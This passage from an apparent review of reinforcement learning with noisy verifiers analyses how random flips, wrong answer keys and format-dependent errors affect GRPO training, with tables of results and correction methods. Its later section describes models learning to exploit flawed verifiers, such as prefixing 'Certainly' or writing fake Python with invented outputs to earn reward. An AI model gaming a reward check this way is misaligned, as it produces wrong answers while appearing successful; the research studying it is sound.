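| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | rollout | 10% / 10% | 2 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | rollout | 40% / 50% | – | 65.7 | 35.0 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | rollout | 30% / 40% | – | 52.8 | 52.6 |
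| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | rollout | 30% / 40% | – | 52.2 | 24.9 |

### Why the studies disagree

The unit of flipping (whole groups or single rollouts) is the best-supported explanation, because Plesner and colleagues varied it while holding everything else fixed. The effect also follows from the mathematics of GRPO. Suppose all 16 rollouts for a problem are correct. Inverting the whole group gives 16 equal rewards, and GRPO makes no update. Flipping each reward separately with a probability of 10% leaves at least one correct rollout unrewarded in 81% of such groups. If there is exactly one, its advantage is −√15, or −3.9, and the update strongly lowers the probability of a correct program. All-correct groups are common when a model has nearly mastered its training set. When a policy is right 90% of the time, errors of 10% in both directions shrink the average GRPO update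 to 0.80 of its error-free size if they affect whole groups, but to 0.62 if they affect single rollouts.

Lv and colleagues expected the opposite. They flipped whole questions because they thought that flipping single responses would merely slow convergence. However, they used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the predecessor of GRPO. PPO compares a reward with the prediction of a second network, the critic, rather than with the group's mean. If all four rollouts answer an inverted question correctly, their rewards all fall below the critic's prediction and all four rollouts lose probability. PPO therefore lacks the cancellation that protects GRPO, and the robustness of Qwen2.5-7B needs another explanation.

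Differences in training budget are part of the explanation. Plesner and colleagues trained on each problem about 33 times in 260 steps, with new flips each time, so errors on a problem could cancel out. Lv and colleagues' model had trained on at most 19,200 of its 57,000 questions by step 150, where their plots end, so errors had to cancel across questions. Accuracy had levelled off by then, so any difference in learning speed no longer showed. Cai and colleagues trained for a single epoch, at three times the learning rate of the other two studies. The higher rate might explain why noise damaged their model's general knowledge, but nobody has isolated it as the cause.

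Lv and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues used no KL penalty and found mostly small losses, whereas El Mansouri and colleagues used one and found large losses. This fits the previous section's explanation that a penalty can turn a weaker signal into a permanent loss. However, Cai and colleagues used a penalty with β set to 0.001, which is too weak to matter much by that explanation. The studies also differ in so many other ways that this pattern is weak evidence.

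Clipping probably explains less. Plesner and colleagues show that once a token's probability has moved beyond the clipping limits, the contributions of A and −A no longer cancel in the objective. The remainder pulls the probability back towards the permitted range. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping does not alter the main trend when steps are small.

Model family matters, but neither Llama nor Qwen models are consistently more tolerant of random reward errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' mathematics runs but not on MBPP, where its single noisy runs peaked between 64.3% and 67.8%, compared with 65.8% with clean rewards. By contrast, in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points, while Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 with identical error rates.

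The measured loss can depend on whether a study reports peak or final scores. With half of all groups flipped, Qwen3 8B had an average peak of 59.9% on MBPP, but the average had dropped to 34.7% by step 259. Reporting only the peak would understate the loss by 25 points.

### Whether false positives cost more than false negatives

Two verifiers can have the same J but make opposite kinds of error. According to the theory in the previous section, how often the policy already solves a question determines which kind does more harm under GRPO, while only J should matter under Dr. GRPO.

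Plesner and colleagues ran 25 combinations of the two rates, but explain that their own design cannot answer the question. For each group they tossed one coin to decide whether all passes become fails and another to decide whether all fails become passes. If both coins come up, the group is inverted. If only one does, all rewards are equal and the advantages vanish. With false positive rate a and false negative rate b, the advantages are therefore

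- A with probability (1 − a)(1 − b)
- −A with probability ab
- 0 otherwise

Swapping a and b changes none of these probabilities. A verifier with 5% false positives and 50% false negatives gives the same distribution of updates as its mirror image. (The format penalties change this only negligibly.)

The sweep still helps measure how much scores vary by chance. Two settings that swap the false positive and false negative rates are the same experiment, so any gap between their scores is luck. The best score was 86.0% with 15% false positives and 50% false negatives, and 88.6% with the rates swapped. Single runs can therefore differ by 2.6 points by chance, which is more than the whole estimated loss from flipping 30% of groups.

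Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. Accuracy peaked at 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and at 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, accuracy then declined while the rewards it gave kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct outcomes, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones, which suggests that false positives caused the worse result. However, each judge assessed a different policy's programs, the errors were not random, and there was only one run per judge.

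El Mansouri and colleagues' results with two reward models (networks trained to score answers) seem to contradict the theory that a higher J (one minus both error rates) means better training under Dr. GRPO. They estimated error rates of 2.0% false positives and 39.2% false negatives for AceMath-7B-RM, and 21.6% and 32.4% for a model built on Llama-3.1-8B. AceMath's J is therefore higher, at 0.59 against 0.46, yet Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.52% accuracy with AceMath and 63.98% with the other model. Either false negatives harm training more than the theory predicts, or error rates measured on a calibration set are a poor guide to the errors a policy meets in training. The second seems more likely, because the wrong answers in that set were made by altering numbers in correct answers, not taken from the policy's own mistakes.

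So the question is open. A fair test would flip the rewards of individual responses, with only false positives in one arm and only false negatives in the other at the same J, and repeat both arms with several seeds on easy and hard questions.

### Correcting for known error rates

If one knows how often the verifier errs, one can try to undo the effect on the update. Backward correction, which Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both adapt from work on noisy labels, replaces the observed reward r̃ with

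r̂ = (r̃ − a) / J

The corrected reward is wrong for any single response, but its average equals the true reward. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7, so a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. On average, a correct response receives 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, and an incorrect one receives 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, which is 0.

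Forward correction, from Cai and colleagues, leaves the reward alone and sets the number by which the update multiplies each response:

w = r̃ − (1 − b)

In the example, a rewarded response gets +0.2 and an unrewarded one gets −0.8. Correct responses then average 0 and incorrect ones average −0.7, or −J, so the policy learns only by moving away from incorrect responses. The method needs only the false negative rate, and it avoids dividing by J, which would magnify chance fluctuations when J is small.

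Ordinary GRPO would cancel both corrections. Each is the observed reward after a shift and a rescaling, and subtracting the group mean removes the shift while dividing by the standard deviation removes the rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the division by the group's standard deviation, and for forward correction they skip the group mean too. El Mansouri and colleagues' noise-corrected GRPO keeps the mean but divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that clean rewards would have had:

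advantage = (r̂ − m) / √Z, with Z = Var(r̂) − [ m b(1 − b) + (1 − m) a(1 − a) ] / J²

where m is the group mean of r̂. The bracket removes the spread that the errors add. In a large group with half of the responses rewarded, m is 0.57 and Z is 0.245:

| Method | If rewarded | If not rewarded | Average for correct | Average for incorrect | Must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected GRPO | +1 | −1 | +0.60 | −0.80 | nothing |
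| Backward correction, before any baseline | +1.29 | −0.14 | 1 | 0 | a and b |
| Forward correction | +0.20 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.70 | b |
| Noise-corrected GRPO | +1.44 | −1.44 | +0.87 | −1.15 | a and b |

The last row restores the averages that GRPO would produce with a perfect verifier. The estimate can break down in small groups. For example, with error rates of 20% and 30% and one rewarded response out of eight, Z is −0.11, which has no real square root. El Mansouri and colleagues replace such values with a small positive floor, whose size then determines how large the update is.

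Correction also requires estimates of the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions, whose answers they knew, falsified half of the answers, and counted the reward model's mistakes. On GSM8K this gives 747 correct and 747 incorrect examples, enough to guarantee an estimate of J within about a fifth of its true value. Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by sending a random 10% of the rejected responses to TinyV, a small language model that rechecks them. If a rule-based verifier accepts 400 responses and TinyV overturns 10 of the rejections in its sample, the estimate is 100 false negatives among 500 correct responses, or 20%. This assumes that the verifier never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV's judgments are correct. It also assumes that errors are random, and the next section shows that forward correction fails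 on persistent wrong labels.

### What the corrections gain

With artificial noise of 10% and 20% on GSM8K, El Mansouri and colleagues' correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 59.84% to 71.04% and Qwen3-0.6B's from 69.40% to 71.17%. With heavier noise, the correction recovered only part of the loss. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH from 24.87% to 31.58%, still more than 20 points below the model's accuracy without noise. With real reward models, the largest gains were 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 points in programming.

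Some of these gains are hard to attribute to the correction. The 71.04% is more than five points above what the same model reached with clean rewards, which the correction can at best imitate. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction has a regularising effect. A simpler possibility is that it acts as a change of hyperparameters. Under Dr. GRPO, backward correction only divides every advantage by J, which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1/J and the KL penalty's β by J. An uncorrected run with those settings would be the natural comparison.

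One of their experiments also serves as an unintended test of how much accuracy varies by chance. For GRPO, they tried replacing r̃ with r̂ while still dividing by the ordinary standard deviation, which by their own proof leaves the update unchanged. With one reward model, accuracy nonetheless fell from 76.47% to 72.82%. Because the two versions are the same algorithm, the drop must come from chance or some detail of the implementation, though they took it as confirmation that the variance must be adjusted. The drop of 3.65 points is larger than the 2.65 points that the full correction gained with that reward model.

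Cai and colleagues' gains are smaller and better replicated. With an ordinary rule-based verifier and no artificial noise, forward correction raised average pass@1 over six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points on four models, compared with training on uncorrected rewards. Pass@8 rose on two of the models and fell slightly on the other two. They also used TinyV only to restore the rewards of wrongly rejected answers. That should have reduced the noise, yet it lowered pass@1 on three of the four models. The benefit of forward correction may therefore come less from knowing the false negative rate than from dropping GRPO's usual normalisation. Their sensitivity test fits this reading, because when the actual false negative rate was 20%, giving the method any value from 10% to 30% made little difference.

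## Reference answers that stay wrong throughout training

A wrong entry in an answer key stays wrong on every pass through the data, so the error does not cancel out as random errors do. Zhu and Kang measured the harm most directly, by training a mathematics model on labels that were all wrong and five larger models on database questions that human annotators had often answered wrongly.

### Making sure that the wrong answers are wrong

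Zhu and Kang started from about 15,300 mathematics problems, each labelled with an answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checking program had classified as incorrect. An earlier study, discussed in a later section, had trained on these labels and lost surprisingly little accuracy. But when Zhu and Kang read 20 of the labels, they found that eight were correct. Some of the problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise the right answer because it was written in a different form.

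To remove labels that were actually correct from the supposedly wrong ones, the researchers had GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, list every valid answer to each problem, and a symbolic checker compared each label with that list. GPT-5 then re-examined the labels that still counted as wrong. The researchers read 100 of GPT-5's verdicts, added the kinds of mistake they found to its instructions, and repeated the process with a new sample. The last sample of 100 contained no mistakes, which puts GPT-5's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

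This procedure excluded 16.4% of the problems and left 12,769. Zhu and Kang point out that if GPT-5 Pro lists a wrong answer, the only harm is the loss of a usable problem. Omitting a valid answer matters more, because it could leave a correct label in the set, which would make the measured harm from wrong labels too small. Their first sample suggests that this may have happened. If only 16.4% of the labels had been correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones, as theirs did, only about 1% of the time.

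### What the wrong labels cost

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for about 600 steps, or three passes through the problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. With every label wrong, final accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with correct labels on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC. AIME and AMC are American school competitions, and AIME is harder. The average gap was 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and grew to 9.8 points at 100%.

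They conclude that no level of label error is safe, but the evidence is much stronger for high error rates than for low ones. They graded with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed response per question. A loss of 10 points on the 60 AIME questions is six questions. If two models each answered half of the questions correctly and independently of each other, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 9.1 points on AIME and 3.2 points on MATH-500. The choice of questions therefore can't easily explain the MATH-500 loss, but the AIME loss alone would be weak evidence. An appendix gives losses of 8.6, 11.4 and 8.9 points for what appears to be the same comparison on MATH-500, AIME and AMC.

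None of this accounts for differences between training runs, and Zhu and Kang do not state how many seeds they used. In the MBPP experiments of the previous section, two equivalent settings differed by 2.6 points by chance, so a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise could easily be chance too. The steady decline across the whole range of noise rates is better evidence than the result at any single rate.

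The run on wrong labels reached its best accuracy around step 200 and then declined, while the run on correct labels kept improving until about step 600. A developer with a reliable validation set would have stopped the run on wrong labels early and lost less accuracy. A validation set with the same kind of wrong labels would not have shown the decline.

Zhu and Kang also tried rewarding every response that put its final answer in a box, whatever the answer was. Training with this format-only reward produced scores 1.2 to 5.6 points higher than training on the wrong labels. So the model could have done at least as well without any labels.

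Random labels did far more damage. When each label was a random integer from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, even though the researchers stopped training after two passes. Chance matches may explain the drop, although a random integer should nearly always be an inactive label and Zhu and Kang did not test this explanation. Each training step used 1,024 rollouts. If all of them end in an integer within the range, about one per step matches its label by luck, and a lone match among 16 rollouts receives an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. Over some 400 steps, training would strongly reinforce hundreds of arbitrary answers, with no correct labels to outweigh them and no KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves.

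The wrong labels also reduced the range of problems the model could solve. In pass@k, the model trained on correct labels led all the others by 4.6 to 16.6 points. The model trained on wrong labels beat the untrained model only at k = 1 and trailed it by up to 6.1 points at larger k. It had apparently become slightly more reliable on its first attempt but lost some solutions it could previously find on later attempts. It is unclear how the k responses were sampled, because the only evaluation temperature in the paper is 0, which would make them all identical.

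### Why a model learns its own mistakes so easily

The policy earned about 2.5 times as much reward when trained on wrong labels as when trained on correct ones. Its entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different continuations, was 9% lower on average. The wrong labels are answers the model had already given, so it produces them often. In what Zhu and Kang call a "confirmation bias loop", training rewards rollouts that give these answers and makes them more common, leaving fewer rollouts with other answers.

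Responses became 5.2% to 23.9% shorter than those of the model trained on correct labels. On AIME, the average fell from 1,343 tokens to 932. Zhu and Kang interpret the shorter responses as a sign of weaker reasoning, which fits the lower accuracy, though shorter responses are not necessarily worse.

The choice of problems strengthens the loop. The set contains only problems that the model had answered incorrectly, so the wrong answer tends to be common among its rollouts and the right one rare. Part of the gap in reward therefore reflects how hard these problems are when the labels are correct. Yang and colleagues predict that correct answers can win on mislabelled questions if the policy starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the one in the key, but this set doesn't meet that condition. When every label is wrong, there are also no correctly labelled problems from which progress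 could carry over. The design is close to a worst case, because many errors in an ordinary answer key, such as misprints, are answers that the policy would hardly ever give.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports an experiment in which each label was the majority answer among the policy's own rollouts. Accuracy rose, then fell sharply after the share of correct majority answers had begun to shrink. When the researchers removed the wrong majority answers and trained on the rest, performance remained stable, so the wrong labels were the main cause of the collapse. However, these labels change with the policy, so wrong labels can lead to more wrong labels, which cannot happen with a fixed answer key.

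Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models tolerated similar labels better. They replaced a share of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% replaced, most models stayed close to the accuracy they reached with correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, deteriorated when 50% or more were wrong.

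These results conflict less than they seem to. Rahman and colleagues used only problems that the model solved at least once and at most 15 times in 16 attempts, so the model could already produce a correct answer to every one. It is also easier to keep a gain than to match a model trained on correct labels. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 30 points on MATH-500 from training on eight correctly labelled problems, so a model of this kind can lose several points to wrong labels and still finish far above where it started.

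In their Llama runs on mathematics, the training reward curves were nearly identical at every noise rate, which means that the model fitted wrong answers about as readily as right ones. A developer who watched only those curves would not have noticed that most of the labels were wrong.

### Five algorithms that did not help

Developers would like an algorithm that tolerates wrong labels, because correcting them is slow. Zhu and Kang tested five variants of GRPO with half of the labels wrong:

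- Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation
- forward correction, to which they supplied the true noise rate
- DAPO, which discards groups whose rewards are all equal and raises the upper clipping limit
- TIS, which adds to DAPO a correction for differences between the policy that samples the rollouts and the one being updated
- SAPO, which adapts the clipping to the advantages

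None of them beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the tests at once, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct labels.

Forward correction with a false negative rate of 50%, for example, gives a weight of +0.5 to a response that matches the label and −0.5 to any other response. If a question's correct answer is 12 but its label is 15, the response of 15 gets +0.5 and the response of 12 gets −0.5, so the update still favors the wrong answer. The correction would have to reverse the signs on this question but not on correctly labelled ones, and an overall noise rate does not identify which questions need the reversal.

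The test of forward correction may also have been weaker than intended. The paper's hyperparameter table lists GRPO's advantage estimator for every algorithm. If forward correction used it too, the normalisation cancelled the correction (see the previous section), and the run was ordinary GRPO.

DAPO fails for a different reason. Active wrong labels produce groups with mixed rewards, and DAPO keeps those groups. It discards groups in which every reward is 0, but these would not have changed the policy anyway, so discarding them only saves computation.

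Making half of the labels permanently wrong is still much less harmful than flipping half of the rewards at random, which made training collapse in the previous section's experiments. Random flips at that rate make J zero on every question, whereas persistent errors leave half of the questions with correct labels, and what the policy learns from those carries over to other questions. At low rates, random flips seem to be the less harmful of the two, since flipping all the rewards in 20% of groups lowered the MBPP score by only 0.6 points. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

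Zhu and Kang conclude that high-quality data remains essential. Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm, sponsored the study, and Kang is affiliated with it. The lab's post on the results, *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), opens with the cost of reliable answers and the boom in data-labelling companies. According to the post's legal notice, the firm may have a financial interest in securities it discusses. That is a reason to look for independent replications, which are possible because the data, model checkpoints and training scripts are public.

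### Correcting labels during training

An algorithm that treats all questions alike cannot identify wrong labels, but the policy's own answers may help. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, half of them with wrong labels, and recorded the most common answer among eight rollouts for each problem. Early in training, the accuracy of these majority answers rose at nearly the same rate on mislabelled problems as on correctly labelled ones. Later, accuracy on the mislabelled problems fell behind. They call the early phase "early correctness coherence" and attribute it to progress that carries over from correctly labelled problems.

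Their method, online label refinement, uses this phase to correct wrong labels. It leaves all labels unchanged for the first few passes through the data. After that, it replaces a label with the majority answer if the share of rollouts giving that answer has been rising and that answer has been the majority answer more often than any other so far.

For the question with the correct answer 12 and the label 15, suppose that 12 is the majority answer in each of five passes, with 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 of the eight rollouts. A straight line fitted to these shares rises by 0.0875 per pass, above the threshold of 0.05, so the method changes the label to 12. If the policy had drifted towards 15 instead, 15 would have met the same conditions and the wrong label would have stayed. The method therefore depends on correct answers becoming the majority before the policy learns the wrong labels.

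The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests, in per cent. The untrained model scored 24.8%.

| Wrong labels | Inactive | Inactive, with refinement | Active | Active, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

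Active labels did more harm at every noise rate, as the theory predicts. With 90% of labels inactive, the 80 remaining correct labels were enough to raise the model's score by more than 11 points, whereas with 90% active the model ended below its starting level. At a noise rate of 50%, the difference is only 0.6 points in the table, but it was about 6 points on two 8-billion-parameter models. The experiment may overstate the harm of active labels, because Yang and colleagues kept choosing them from the policy's latest mistakes, whereas an ordinary wrong label can become inactive.

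With half of the labels wrong, the model did no better than one that Yang and colleagues trained without labels, which scored 36.9%. They rewarded that model for agreeing with its own majority answer. Half-wrong labels therefore appear to be no more useful than the model's own consensus, unless something separates the correct labels from the wrong ones.

Refinement raised the average in every row, by 3.6 points for inactive labels and 3.9 points for active ones. The gains for active labels seem sensitive to the settings, though. At a noise rate of 50%, training without refinement reached 35.5%. Refinement reached 41.9% with a threshold of 0.05, but only 35.4% to 37.4% with five other thresholds between 0 and 0.2. Changing the length of the initial phase also reduced the gain to less than 2 points. With inactive labels, every threshold gave some improvement.

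Luck seems to have played a part in these scores. Seventeen of the 20 averages in the table lie either between 35% and 39% or between 44% and 45%, as if some runs made a particular breakthrough and the rest did not. Yang and colleagues do not report how many seeds they used, so readers cannot tell how often refinement causes the breakthrough and how often it would happen anyway.

A later paper, *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), presents a software framework for training with few or unreliable labels. It reports a test of online label refinement on Qwen3-4B-Base at the same five noise rates, again with gains in every setting. But the two teams overlap, and the largest gains, 8.8 points for inactive labels and 6.4 for active ones, are identical to those in the table. The results probably come from the same runs, and in any case they are not an independent replication.

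### Errors that nobody planted

Artificial errors may differ from the ones annotators make. To study real errors, Zhu and Kang used Text2SQL, the task of translating a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They used the BIRD dataset, which pairs each question with a reference query. The verifier runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results.

The researchers drew 600 training items at random. One proposed corrections, a second checked them, and a third helped resolve the two disagreements. They corrected 372 items (62%), then trained each of five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, once on the original items and once on the corrected ones. They graded the models on 498 other BIRD questions, after Arcwise, an outside team, had corrected 161 of them. Without those corrections, the test would have rewarded models for reproducing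 the annotators' mistakes.

The models trained on the original items scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. Forward correction with the measured error rate of 62% did not help consistently, and left the models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected items. Because all five models lost accuracy, chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though the paper again does not report the number of seeds. The five results are also weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be, because all the models used the same 600 items and the same test.

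Some details remain unsettled. The paper's hyperparameter tables suggest that the corrected set had 588 items where the original had 600, and they give the size of the test as 598. A difference of 12 training items could hardly explain the loss. A more serious question is how much of the loss reflects conventions. Many questions about a database are ambiguous, and a model trained on the original items learns how BIRD's annotators usually resolved them. A corrected test penalises those habits even where the model's command of SQL has not suffered. (A later section describes a medical relabelling trial that raises similar issues.)

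*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied real label errors in programming tasks, using more controls, and found a smaller effect. It used SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in a software project. Hidden tests decide the reward, so they serve as the reference label. Two language models looked for tests that require something the problem report never mentions, such as a particular private function. The researchers counted a suspected error only if the tests rejected an alternative fix that followed the report. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. Two of the researchers judged 45 of the suspect requirements without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed that neither the report nor the code determined 33 of them.

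In the sample of 512 original tasks used for training, such tests affected 74% of the tasks that the untrained model never solved, but only 20% of those it sometimes solved. The flawed tasks that the model never solved almost always produced groups of equal rewards and therefore did little harm. The flawed tasks that it sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of all groups that changed the policy. Dropping the tasks that a model never solves, a common shortcut, brought no improvement because it removes wrong labels that mostly don't affect training and keeps the ones that do.

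Replacing flawed tasks helped. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on either the original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, with three seeds each. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two sets of new programming problems. The effect was smaller than on BIRD, plausibly because the training sets had 314 tasks in common and because a test that is too strict still rewards some correct fixes, while a wrong reference query often rewards none.

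They also found that about a quarter of the distinct programs that passed the tests were wrong. New tests that caught a quarter of these false positives did not detectably change scores on new problems. Three quarters of the false positives remained, so this result cannot show that they are harmless.

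## Verifier errors that depend on how the answer is written

Unlike wrong reference labels, verifier errors triggered by a response's notation or wording can become more or less common during training, as the policy learns to use or avoid that notation or wording.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyses verifiers that accept every correct response and some incorrect ones. The set of wrongly accepted responses stays the same throughout training, but the policy's probability of producing one changes. The average reward is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of a wrongly accepted one, and training can raise either.

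Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response and also every response that contains a certain word. At first, 5% of the policy's responses contain the word, and all of these are wrong. Of the other responses, 20% are correct. The false positive rate is 6%. A response with the word always earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0.2 on average, so GRPO makes the word more common. If the other responses do not improve, the false positive rate reaches 92% and accuracy drops from 19% to 2% by the time 90% of responses contain the word.

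This verifier's J starts at 0.94 and cannot become negative, because the verifier never rejects a correct answer. With random errors, a positive J means that the policy improves, but here the policy gets worse.

### Arithmetic with a faulty verifier

Egashira and colleagues produced such a collapse, and several milder outcomes, in controlled experiments. They trained two open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on sums of three to six decimal numbers from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates problems with computable answers. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new questions with four rollouts each. The algorithm was DAPO, the variant of GRPO described in the previous section. The researchers then built these errors into a perfect verifier, one at a time:

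- random errors, which flip 20% or 50% of the verdicts on either wrong or correct responses
- format-based false negatives, which reject a correct answer if the response contains the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula (or, in a second version, if it lacks that code)
- language-based false negatives, which reject correct answers written in English
- near misses, where the verifier accepts a wrong answer that is within 10% or 100% of the correct value
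- keywords, where the verifier accepts any response that contains "Certainly" or, in another run, "python"

The table shows results on 500 new questions, in per cent:

| Verifier during training | OLMo3 pass@1 | OLMo3 pass@16 | Qwen3 pass@1 | Qwen3 pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 16.2 | 75.8 | 20.6 | 86.2 |
| Perfect | 93.5 | 96.2 | 85.6 | 91.0 |
| Random, 50% false positives | 87.4 | 92.8 | 82.2 | 89.2 |
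| Random, 50% false negatives | 80.0 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 89.4 |
| Rejects displayed formulas | 93.0 | 95.2 | 85.2 | 88.8 |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 54.3 | 70.4 | 69.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 54.3 | 82.6 | 64.3 | 90.0 |
| Accepts "python" | 2.0 | 21.2 | 0.6 | 4.0 |

Format-based false negatives only delayed learning. The models first stopped using the rejected format, then improved much as they would have with a perfect verifier. Random errors also mostly delayed learning, although when the verifier rejected half of OLMo3's correct answers, the model still finished 13.5 points short.

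The language rule began with a false negative rate close to 100%, but even it caused only a longer delay. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 learned to write in a way that the language detector did not recognise as English, so both could earn rewards for correct sums.

Training plateaued when the verifier accepted any answer within 10% of the correct one. For a sum whose answer is 79.637, this rule accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. The false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, after which almost every rollout earned a reward and comparing rollouts within a group gave the policy little to learn from. It is hard to tell how much arithmetic the models had learned by then, because sampling the untrained Qwen3 less randomly, at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1, already raises its pass@1 from 20.6% to 53.3%.

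With the keyword "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of the response and then worked through the sum as before. With "python", they instead wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. One such response gave −33.054 for the sum above. Qwen3's pass@1 fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier. Its pass@16 fell to 4.0%, compared with 86.2% for the untrained model, so training had done more than make the model less reliable at sums it could still do.

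These patterns held across three seeds, with two other algorithms, and on a model with 32 billion parameters. Not all of them held on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python", so the keyword did no harm. But accepting near misses made its accuracy collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, one part in ten thousand, where accuracy reached a plateau. The harm an error does therefore depends on both the verifier and the policy.

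### Conditional advantage

To explain why one keyword is so much worse than another, Egashira and colleagues ask whether responses with the feature tend to be better or worse than the policy's other responses. They call their measure the conditional advantage. For a feature t, it is

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over the rollouts yᵢ in Sₜ

where Sₜ is the set of rollouts that contain the feature and A*(yᵢ) is the advantage that a perfect verifier would have given rollout yᵢ. In a group of four with one correct rollout, the correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If the feature appears in the correct rollout and one wrong rollout, its conditional advantage is +0.58. If it appears only in two wrong ones, it is −0.58.

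The researchers measured conditional advantage in 10,240 responses from the untrained model and selected three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained about 60 copies of OLMo3, each with a verifier that accepted any response containing one particular phrase. Half of these phrases had a positive conditional advantage and half a negative one. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

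| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "Let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread whether they were common or rare, because they accompany correct work, and accuracy reached a plateau. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage came to dominate the model's outputs, and accuracy collapsed. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. Rarer phrases with a negative advantage faded and did little damage.

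Initial frequency probably matters because the advantage of using the phrase shrinks as the policy learns to solve the sums. At the start, a response with the phrase gets a reward of 1, while a typical response without it gets about 0.2. Once the policy solves 90% of the sums without the phrase, using it adds almost nothing to the reward. A rare phrase may not become common before then.

Error rates measured before training would not have predicted these results. "To the result" and "reason step by" were almost equally common, so the two verifiers must have started with similar false positive rates and values of J, yet the final accuracies differed by 66 points. In another experiment, the researchers halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing only those on one side of the correct answer. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, but training with it gave worse results, especially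 for OLMo3, probably because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding differently, saying that the loss follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The four examples do not fit this summary. "Let me verify" has a negative product and did the least harm, while "to the result" has the largest positive product and caused a loss of about 25 points. Conditional advantage and initial frequency therefore need to be considered separately.

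Conditional advantage is more useful for explaining a failure than for preventing one, because calculating it requires a perfect verifier and a guess about which feature the real verifier responds to. The evidence is also limited to one model and one task, with a single run per phrase.

An error can be systematic without occurring every time. When the "python" rule applied to only 80% of the responses with that word, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% it was close to normal. The race described above would explain this too, because once the policy answers more than half of the questions correctly, it earns more from answering them than from using a word that is rewarded half of the time.

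Using a perfect verifier on some steps also helped. With one on every tenth step, performance improved later instead of plateauing, but preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step. In most cases, the models kept the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### How often real verifiers err

Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three common checkers on responses from a strong reasoning model, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. At least about 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. Hugging Face's checker rejected between 5% and 12% of correct answers, depending on the dataset, and a simpler one based on string matching rejected 8% to 22%. On general science questions, where answers vary more in form, the three checkers rejected 42% to 65% of correct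 answers. They also rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

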